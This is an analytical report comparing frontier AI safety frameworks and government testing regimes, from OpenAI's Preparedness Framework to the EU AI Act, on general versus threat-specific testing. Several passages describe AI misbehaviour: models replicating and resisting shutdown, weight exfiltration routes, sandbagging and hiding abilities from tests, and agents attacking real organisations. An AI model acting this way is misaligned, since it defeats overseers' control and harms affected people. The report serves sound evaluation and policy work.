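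Testing what a model is inclined to do would address the cause more directly, but evaluators must still choose which situations to put the model in. Like any scenario test, these tests can therefore miss situations, as the opposite results of OpenAI's and AISI's tests of Astra showed.

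## How developers' safety frameworks divide their testing

A developer's safety framework lists in advance the test results that will make the developer act. Its wording shows how much the developer relies on signs of general ability and on evidence about particular threats. Frameworks differ in what triggers a deeper test, what sets the threshold for stronger safeguards, and how the developer handles risks it has not listed.

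The frameworks are weaker evidence of what companies do in practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve companies for the research organisation SaferAI, that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its testing, although its framework had committed it to sharing the results. A company may also test more than its framework requires.

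### OpenAI's draft of 2023

In the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would deploy only models that rated medium or below with their safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that still rated critical.

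Model autonomy is an enabling capability, which OpenAI called a prerequisite for a model to escape the company's systems, improve itself or acquire resources. A model at the medium level could set up a rented server or complete a paid freelance job. A model at the critical level could survive and replicate without detailed instructions, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to replicate could probably also plan across many fields, which resembles the coverage argument for precursor tests.

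OpenAI described the four categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It said the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", categories of risk not yet identified. Its preparedness team would follow new research, watch for misuse and argue for adding categories. Watching for misuse can reveal a danger only after somebody has tried it, so the team relied mainly on reading and imagination to find wholly new risks.

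The draft mostly used specific threats to decide what to test for, but it used a more general measure to decide when to test. OpenAI would repeat its evaluations as often as needed, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A developer can apply this rule without a threat model, because increases in effective compute make models more capable at almost everything.

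### The five criteria of 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the draft in April 2025. OpenAI now gives an ability its closest attention, as a "tracked category", only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
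- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale, at that cost or with that actor's resources using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would suffer the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

The first criterion deliberately excludes unlisted risks, because OpenAI tracks an ability only after somebody has traced how it could lead to harm. The second favours dangers that can be tested well. Three categories qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

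Self-improvement is the only enabling capability among OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI justified including it on the grounds that a rapid acceleration in AI abilities could cause harms that would be hard to predict. The company accepted this category even though the last steps leading to harm could not be specified.

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This counts help given to people, which METR's 2024 protocol and RE-Bench did not measure. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it either works as a research agent that outperforms human scientists or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic, about twofold and perhaps threefold,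 would fall well short of that fivefold speedup.

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful uplift, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The fixed baseline matters when models improve in small steps. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the one before, no single release would look alarming beside its predecessor, but the chance would end up at about 2.5 times its starting level.

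OpenAI also changed the first of its two conditions for Critical ability in cybersecurity. The 2023 draft required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but the 2025 version requires this only for many hardened critical systems. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on evidence from one browser and one operating system, which would have been much further from meeting the 2023 condition.

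### Cheap tests first, expensive tests on request

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of testing. Every model it covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests used as proxies for a threshold. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. "Deep dives" require more resources and include expert attempts to misuse the model, assessments by outsiders, and laboratory studies with people.

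OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the automated test results. If no score is concerning, the group may decide that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a deep dive. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's order of assessment, except that OpenAI's automated tests are already tied to a listed threat.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the changes, OpenAI said it needed tests it could repeat quickly because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based only on doublings of training compute could miss such improvements. The new framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, to agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones even if only staff use them, and to major changes in how customers can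 use an existing model.

### Long-range autonomy and replication

OpenAI split its old model autonomy category into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and made long-range autonomy and replication "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. The other research categories are undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

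OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This differs from the ability that METR measures with its time horizon, although the name suggests something similar. A model that could work alone for a month would meet OpenAI's definition only if the month's work amounted to a threat OpenAI had already described. Testing for long-range autonomy in this sense therefore doesn't help to cover threats missing from OpenAI's list.

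OpenAI defines replication in the opposite way, as harm that its tracked categories leave out. To meet the definition, a model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. This excludes much of what replication would probably involve, such as breaking through strong security to steal the model's own weights, which would use its cyber abilities. A model that paid for its servers through fraud, and then did severe harm without hacking or biology, would still qualify. A model could become very hard to shut down long before it met this definition.

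OpenAI said it moved both abilities because their threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature" for a tracked category. It added that the abilities might qualify later and that it would invest in studying them. Cohere, another AI developer, gave a similar reason for leaving autonomy and replication out of its framework. Stelling and colleagues quote its complaint that studies of these risks often lack "clear theoretical threat models".

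This reasoning is practical because a threshold may oblige a company to hold back a valuable model, so someone has to decide what level of ability is dangerous and which safeguards would be enough. A threat model helps with both decisions. But precursor tests are meant to cover threats that nobody has modeled. If an ability can have a threshold only once its threat model is mature, no threshold will cover those threats.

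Autonomy still matters at a later stage of OpenAI's process. Once a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI plans to address long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment. In that report, OpenAI may argue that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and a short time horizon would support that argument. As horizons lengthen, the company has to rely on evidence about the model's inclinations, on monitoring, or on restricting what the model can access.

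### What critics said about the revision

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

The blogger thezvi rejected this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The 2023 draft had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and he argued that society could not cope with that even with warning. He also argued more generally that a company must track risks "long before they become problems". He was writing about persuasion, but the point applies at least as well to autonomy and replication. An immature threat model is normal for a danger that is still distant.

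AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old, but "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". It praised the clearer link between tests and safeguards and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. It criticized OpenAI for not saying how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked. That weakness affects any kind of test, since a well-chosen threshold achieves little if a company can meet it with weak safeguards.

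The 2025 version also dropped OpenAI's promise to search for unknown risks. In the main text, OpenAI says only that it will review its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and its summary of the changes does not mention the removal. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the 2023 draft had made responsible for the search. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

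In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI's frameworks again cover persuasion in some form. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

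### OpenAI's additions in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. It has since rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, and apparently had not published a new version by early December 2026.

OpenAI has, however, added rules outside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face intrusion, said the company needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Before the intrusion, OpenAI had monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier training runs, not every run in which a model used tools. Tracking long-range autonomy more closely would not necessarily have closed that gap, because the problem was where OpenAI applied its safeguards.

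OpenAI's new rules combine a general trigger with a specific one. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not anyone has identified a threat the model could carry out. Once it decided that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

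In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before it could move from isolated research to use by staff, and another before release. Each increase in a model's access is therefore an occasion for testing. A general score would not have revealed a change in access, which the summer's incidents suggest matters a great deal.

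### A general measure for shared thresholds

OpenAI then proposed thresholds based on general ability for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

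(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

The proposal would require a developer to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, the developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI argues that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If so, a general measure is a reasonable trigger, because the difficulty affects every threat at once. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

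Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. TechCrunch reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges two of them: the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of 2, although neither predicts the passage better.

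Perplexity's failure to capture reasoning is more worrying. Much of companies' recent progress has come from training models to reason, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, and the other evaluations would have to detect it. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. And nobody has shown at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous, which is the usual difficulty with a precursor score.

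### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic changed its policy on replication before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. In 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a general checkpoint for autonomy and added thresholds for AI research. When a model reaches the checkpoint, the company tests it more and prepares safeguards faster, but the safeguards are not automatically required.

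A score for general autonomy therefore justifies a closer look, but does not by itself justify expensive safeguards. Reaching an AI research threshold requires more than a closer look, even though these thresholds don't describe a particular catastrophe either.

Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026 and publishes Risk Reports under it. METR reviewed one of these reports in the autumn. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold showed that a threshold for AI research can be hard to apply even with internal data.

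Google DeepMind ties its early-warning tests to "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a serious risk without further safeguards. The tests should alert the company before a model reaches such a level, so they depend on the timing assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart set out.

The version that Stelling and colleagues graded was the only one of the twelve to cover all four areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also treats instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal, as part of the risk of losing control. Apollo Research tested similar abilities as precursors to scheming, with poor results.

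### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's 2025 framework uses general benchmarks as a first screen. Models that do well enough go on to deeper tests of particular dangers. The screen is inexpensive and requires little knowledge of the threats, but it could miss a specialised model whose general scores are ordinary.

Meta's 2025 framework starts by naming catastrophic outcomes, then describes threat scenarios that could produce them and lists the abilities each scenario would need. Meta calls these abilities "enabling capabilities", but it derives them from one scenario at a time, so they may not be abilities that many harmful plans share.

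One of Meta's outcomes is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company network protected by current best practices. Meta's examples of these practices include fully updated software and multi-factor authentication. AISI's Zero Energy range, which the Astra models solved, comes close to testing this outcome. An evaluator can compare each of the range's conditions, such as its missing software updates, with Meta's outcome to see what remains untested.

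Meta's precise thresholds cover only outcomes that somebody has listed, which is the usual limitation of scenario testing. Precise thresholds also make it easier for outsiders to hold a company to them, which the company may not want. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

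### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

A company whose models are well behind the best may not be able to afford a full set of scenario tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such companies. A developer that adopts it treats a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set level on every general benchmark, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
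- It scores below a set level on every inexpensive benchmark for a listed danger, such as questions about laboratory protocols or tests of finding software flaws.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails even one of these conditions by scoring too high, the developer must test it for hazardous abilities and prepare the corresponding safeguards. METR leaves the exact limits blank but gives reference points. On one set of laboratory protocol questions, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%, and the developer should choose a limit significantly below both.

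The second and third conditions help catch specialised models that a general screen can miss. A model trained on genetic sequences would get fuller testing because of its training data alone. The second condition should catch a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

METR's example sets the general threshold below the best models of early 2024, which makes it a relative assessment in the Frontier Model Forum's sense. The fixed date matters because a limit that allowed any model behind the current frontier would rise every time a competitor released a better model, even a dangerous one.

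The fuller tests also use precursors, which are tasks that seem necessary for the dangerous ability. Evaluators look for precursors that the model cannot do even after a serious effort at elicitation. They may also argue from the model's general ability by comparing it with that of a previously tested model. The developer repeats the process whenever effective compute grows fourfold, and at least every six months in case better tools or further training have improved an existing model.

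METR warns that this later part of the template may not be adequate for companies at the frontier. Even for a developer far behind the frontier, the template gives little protection against dangers that require neither high general ability nor skill in a field the template lists.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. These four areas count equally. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored each area, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

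Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and Microsoft at 18%, which was also the median. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic's grades are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and don't cover the rewritten version 3.

Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, which means working out how a danger would lead to harm. xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal paths, and no company gave probabilities or severities for its scenarios. If a company bases its thresholds on specific threats but does not publish its threat model, outsiders cannot check what a test result means.

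Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding risks that nobody has listed. Amazon and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that attempts to break their models might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for discovering new categories of risk. OpenAI's 2023 draft would probably have scored higher, since it made a team responsible for looking for them.

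Developers get credit on this criterion for committing to look for new risks. They get none for a trigger based on general ability, although such a trigger could lead them to examine a model whose danger nobody had foreseen. Companies with low scores may therefore still have some protection against unlisted risks. But a general trigger only leads to more tests, and if those all concern listed threats, the developer may still miss an unlisted one.

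The grades have other limits. They are based on whether a company has made a commitment, not on how good it is, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. They also leave out practices described only outside the frameworks. Anthropic, for example, received no credit for the open-ended attempts to find harmful behaviour that it described in a 2022 research paper. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings depend on what the graders look at. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

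The table compares the frameworks on the three points. The entries describe versions in force in 2025, except for OpenAI's draft and METR's template.

| Framework | What triggers a deeper test | What sets the threshold | What it does about unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | Effective compute more than doubles, or algorithms improve greatly | Levels of ability in four categories, including general autonomy | Promises a continual search for new categories |
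| OpenAI, 2025 | An automated test reaches a preset score, or the advisory group asks | Abilities linked to threat models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Reviews its categories periodically, with no search process |
| Anthropic | A model reaches the general autonomy checkpoint, among other triggers | Abilities in weapons and AI research | Has no search process, though the checkpoint is general |
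| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests raise an alert | Critical capability levels in particular fields | Has no search process |
| Microsoft | General benchmark scores are high enough | Levels of ability in particular dangerous fields | Has no search process, though the first screen is general |
| Meta | A model shows abilities that a threat scenario needs | Catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios leading to them | Has no search process |
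| METR's template | Any general or hazard score is too high, or the training data are specialised | Hazardous abilities in listed fields | Sends every generally capable model for fuller tests, but only of listed dangers |

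## How governments and laws divide their testing

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks at will, but governments can make testing a legal duty. Some governments can also draw on secret intelligence about attackers. They also have to decide which models to test and what to test them for. The UK and the US have government institutes that test models. The European Union mainly regulates what developers must test, and in China a state-backed laboratory has published its own scheme.

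### The UK's listed domains

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI especially worsens, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. A general ability that nobody has linked to a harm would not clearly meet these criteria.

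The agenda also has a "generalised research" programme, which is mostly about measurement rather than precursor testing, despite its name. Its researchers work on elicitation, statistics and predicting the results of new models. AISI's tests for enabling capabilities fall under the autonomous systems area.

In cybersecurity, AISI starts with threat scenarios. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security partners to identify those that could cause significant harm, then defines the abilities a model would need and the expertise an attacker would need to elicit them. Automated tasks give a quick first estimate of a model's abilities but often miss their upper limit, so teams of cyber and AI specialists then work with the model directly and look for the least human help it needs to finish a task. The results help assess human-assisted attacks, which the institute's cyber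 ranges do not measure.

For autonomous systems, AISI borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work back through the events that could combine to cause it. For example, for a model to copy its weights out of a company, it must both reach the weights and avoid detection, so lacking either ability would stop it. But it could reach the weights by stealing a password or by exploiting a software flaw, so it needs only one of those abilities. The tree shows which abilities are necessary, at least for the routes the engineers have thought of.

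UK AISI splits each high-level ability into smaller ones and builds tests for them, as it did with RepliBench. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, sorts its autonomy tasks into simplified AI research, simplified self-replication and "precursors", which it defines as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities. AISI identifies these precursors by working backwards from a harm, much as Barnes described METR doing.

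In a job advertisement from early 2026, UK AISI wrote that risk models for AI agents, including models of how people might lose control of them, "remain far less developed" than those for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This may explain why AISI relies on precursors more in this area than in others. It was hiring a team to improve the risk models and kept testing in the meantime. OpenAI cited immature threat models as its reason for not setting thresholds for long-range autonomy and replication. AISI can test before the models are mature more easily than a company can, because its results inform governments and developers without automatically obliging anyone to hold back a model.

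### What the UK tests have found

The trends report covers more than 30 models tested over two years. AISI's chemistry and biology tests range from question sets to laboratory studies with people. In one study, people without specialist training wrote instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using leading models as for those using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably 95%).

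Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 34% of the group with models would have done so. If 30% of the internet group had, the share would be about 67% in the group with models.

AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates for these studies, so they are difficult to weigh against the inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues. Motivation may also explain some of the link between use and success, since more motivated people might use a model more and work harder in the laboratory.

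Models can succeed at single steps of a task and still have trouble with the whole, as one of the institute's computer-based biology tests showed. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, without being told which sequences to look for. But they struggled to design the whole plasmid, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order.

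AISI found that models' scores on a standard science exam, a measure of general ability, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. A government that knew only a model's general score would therefore know little about how easily a criminal could use its abilities.

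UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's running list of publications, gained several entries in October 2026. After its own agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI described changes to its test security and examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It also set out its view of the technical practices AI developers most urgently need.

Two biology studies published on 26 October bear more directly on how general and specific abilities are related. In one, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools gives less protection, and ordinary programming ability becomes a step in a biological threat scenario. The other study examined protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and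 selective, so developers can weaken the link between a model's general and hazardous abilities, but further training might undo the effect.

### The US and demonstrable risks

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that people can already describe and test, so an enabling capability would fit this remit best as part of one of those dangers.

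The centre's published work has been broader than this wording suggests. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. These comparisons mainly addressed which country's models were better, which did not require a threat model. In July 2026, the centre and AISI assessed the cyber ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

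NIST's most detailed advice on connecting tests to threats predates the change of name. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers. It recommends that before training a model, a developer should write a list of "threat profiles", each of which identifies:

- the people or groups who might misuse the model
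- the chain of tasks they would have to complete
- how relevant the model's abilities are to each task
- the harm that could result.

One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently, so the same test result could mean different things for each. The developer should also record why it thinks the list covers enough threats and how it will add new ones.

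Before writing threat profiles, the developer forecasts what the new model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models already in use. The developer bases the profiles on this forecast, so a general comparison between models helps determine which threats they cover. If the forecast misses an ability, the profiles may also miss the threats that depend on it.

For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, given the tools attackers already have and physical obstacles such as restricted materials. Testing then moves from inexpensive tasks to more precise and costly ones, much as in the Frontier Model Forum's guide.

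The draft also recommends that a proxy task for testing safeguards be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If a well-equipped team fails at the easier task, that is some evidence that a similar attacker would fail at the harder one. This reasoning does not work if the proxy is harder, because an attacker might still succeed at the real task.

NIST's draft *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* covers only deliberate misuse and explicitly excludes accidental harm. It would therefore not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, since nobody ordered the agents to attack. NIST invited comments on the draft until 15 March 2025 and has apparently not issued a final version.

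### US work since September 2026

The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it helped fill the gap left by the misuse guidelines by writing ten voluntary practices with two US security agencies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the practices, which cover incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. They include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

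The centre also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use.

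Scale's research lead said DualChem was partly meant to study how much uplift a novice could get. A question set cannot measure that directly, and DualChem is closer to the hazard-knowledge benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, where scores closely track general ability. Its advantage is that Scale keeps the questions private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. NIST had taken the same approach in July, when it launched a programme to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

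In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. The October guidance and Scale's published benchmark show that work continued, but neither replaces the centre's own evaluations of new models. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not released the text in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell how the framework divides testing between general abilities and specific threats.

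### The EU's general trigger and specific duties

The European Union's AI Act uses a general measure to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest rules. These rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

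A common approximation for the training compute C of a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would use about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross it. Nothing about the model's abilities need change noticeably between the two.

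The Act's preamble calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". This measure includes computation used for later training and for generating artificial training data, but not the computation a model uses when answering. AISI has found that giving agents more of this answering computation changes how capable they appear. A fixed compute threshold may therefore miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when given a long time to reason.

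The law has ways to correct such errors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Specialised models are harder to cover, because these rules apply only to general-purpose models. The genetic-sequence models in the virus-design study might not count as general-purpose, however dangerous they are.

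Once the rules cover a model, the developer must evaluate it and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but these duties also apply to companies that do not sign. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

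Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To help them, the code lists model features that could be sources of risk, including enabling capabilities such as long-horizon planning and automating AI research. Signatories then develop scenarios for each risk they identify, so this search also leads to threat modelling.

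Their evaluations must include "open-ended testing of the model" to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This requirement goes further than most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. Open-ended testing can reveal something that neither a general score nor a prepared scenario would show. But the testers choose where to look and when to stop, so failing to find a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. It is also harder for a regulator to judge whether a company has explored a model thoroughly than whether it has run a named test.

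The code allows some developers to do less testing. If a model is similar to one that has already passed a full assessment, and scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, its developer may be able to treat it as similarly safe. This is the kind of relative assessment the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it also depends on the older model's assessment being right.

### Environment, source and capability in China

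Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, published their risk framework in 2025. It is a proposal for developers, with no legal force. It analyses each danger in three parts: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Like Meta, Shanghai AI Lab uses "enabling capability" to mean whatever ability a particular threat requires.

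The enabling capability, threat source and environment together define the framework's "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. For self-replication, one of the seven risks that the lab tested, the enabling capability is the ability to replicate, and the threat source might be the model or a person who instructs it. The environment includes whether the model can access its own weights and any outside machines.

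A model that can replicate itself in a test poses little immediate danger of doing so if it runs without access to its weights or the internet. The same ability matters more in an agent with permission to manage cloud servers. If the weights are already public, the model doesn't have to steal them. Testing the ability alone cannot distinguish between these cases, so a developer needs the other two parts of the analysis to interpret the result.

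This limit is clearest in the lab's test of collusion, in which several AI agents worked together to defraud targets in a simulated social system. The lab placed the other risks in green, yellow or red zones but gave collusion no zone, because it thought the relationship between a model's ability and risk was not enough to assess it. The agents at Hugging Face were later a real example of the problem.

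The lab also tested all 18 models on general abilities, including coding, mathematics and agentic tasks, and combined the scores into a ranking. But it assigned the risk zones based on tests of the listed dangers. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, while most crossed it for persuasion. The results cover models available by July 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

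Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance argue in *ForesightSafety Bench* that existing frameworks, including the Shanghai one, focus too much on known hazards and too little on emerging and unforeseeable threats. Their benchmark covers 94 kinds of risk, including those involving privacy, robots, scientific misuse and loss of control.

The researchers found that models did well on long-established concerns such as hateful content but much worse on newer ones such as risky autonomy. This supports their view that developers defend best against the dangers they already measure. However, covering 94 risks leaves less room to simulate any of them in depth.

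### The gap between test results and real risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

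Public bodies acknowledge parts of this gap. AISI warns that success on RepliBench does not guarantee success at the equivalent real actions. NIST's draft guidelines say that an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm. Both warnings concern overstating a model's danger, but a model that recognises a test and hides its ability would look safer than it is. A government therefore cannot correct for the gap by assuming that real risk is always lower, or always higher, than its tests suggest.

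The gap affects both kinds of test, but a government can do more to narrow it for a scenario test, such as by adding human defenders to a cyber range or using real laboratory conditions. A general score has no single real situation to compare it with.

### Why the approaches differ

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". NIST's draft also notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded. Such information would help evaluators judge what attackers lack, which they need to know for a scenario test but not for a general benchmark.

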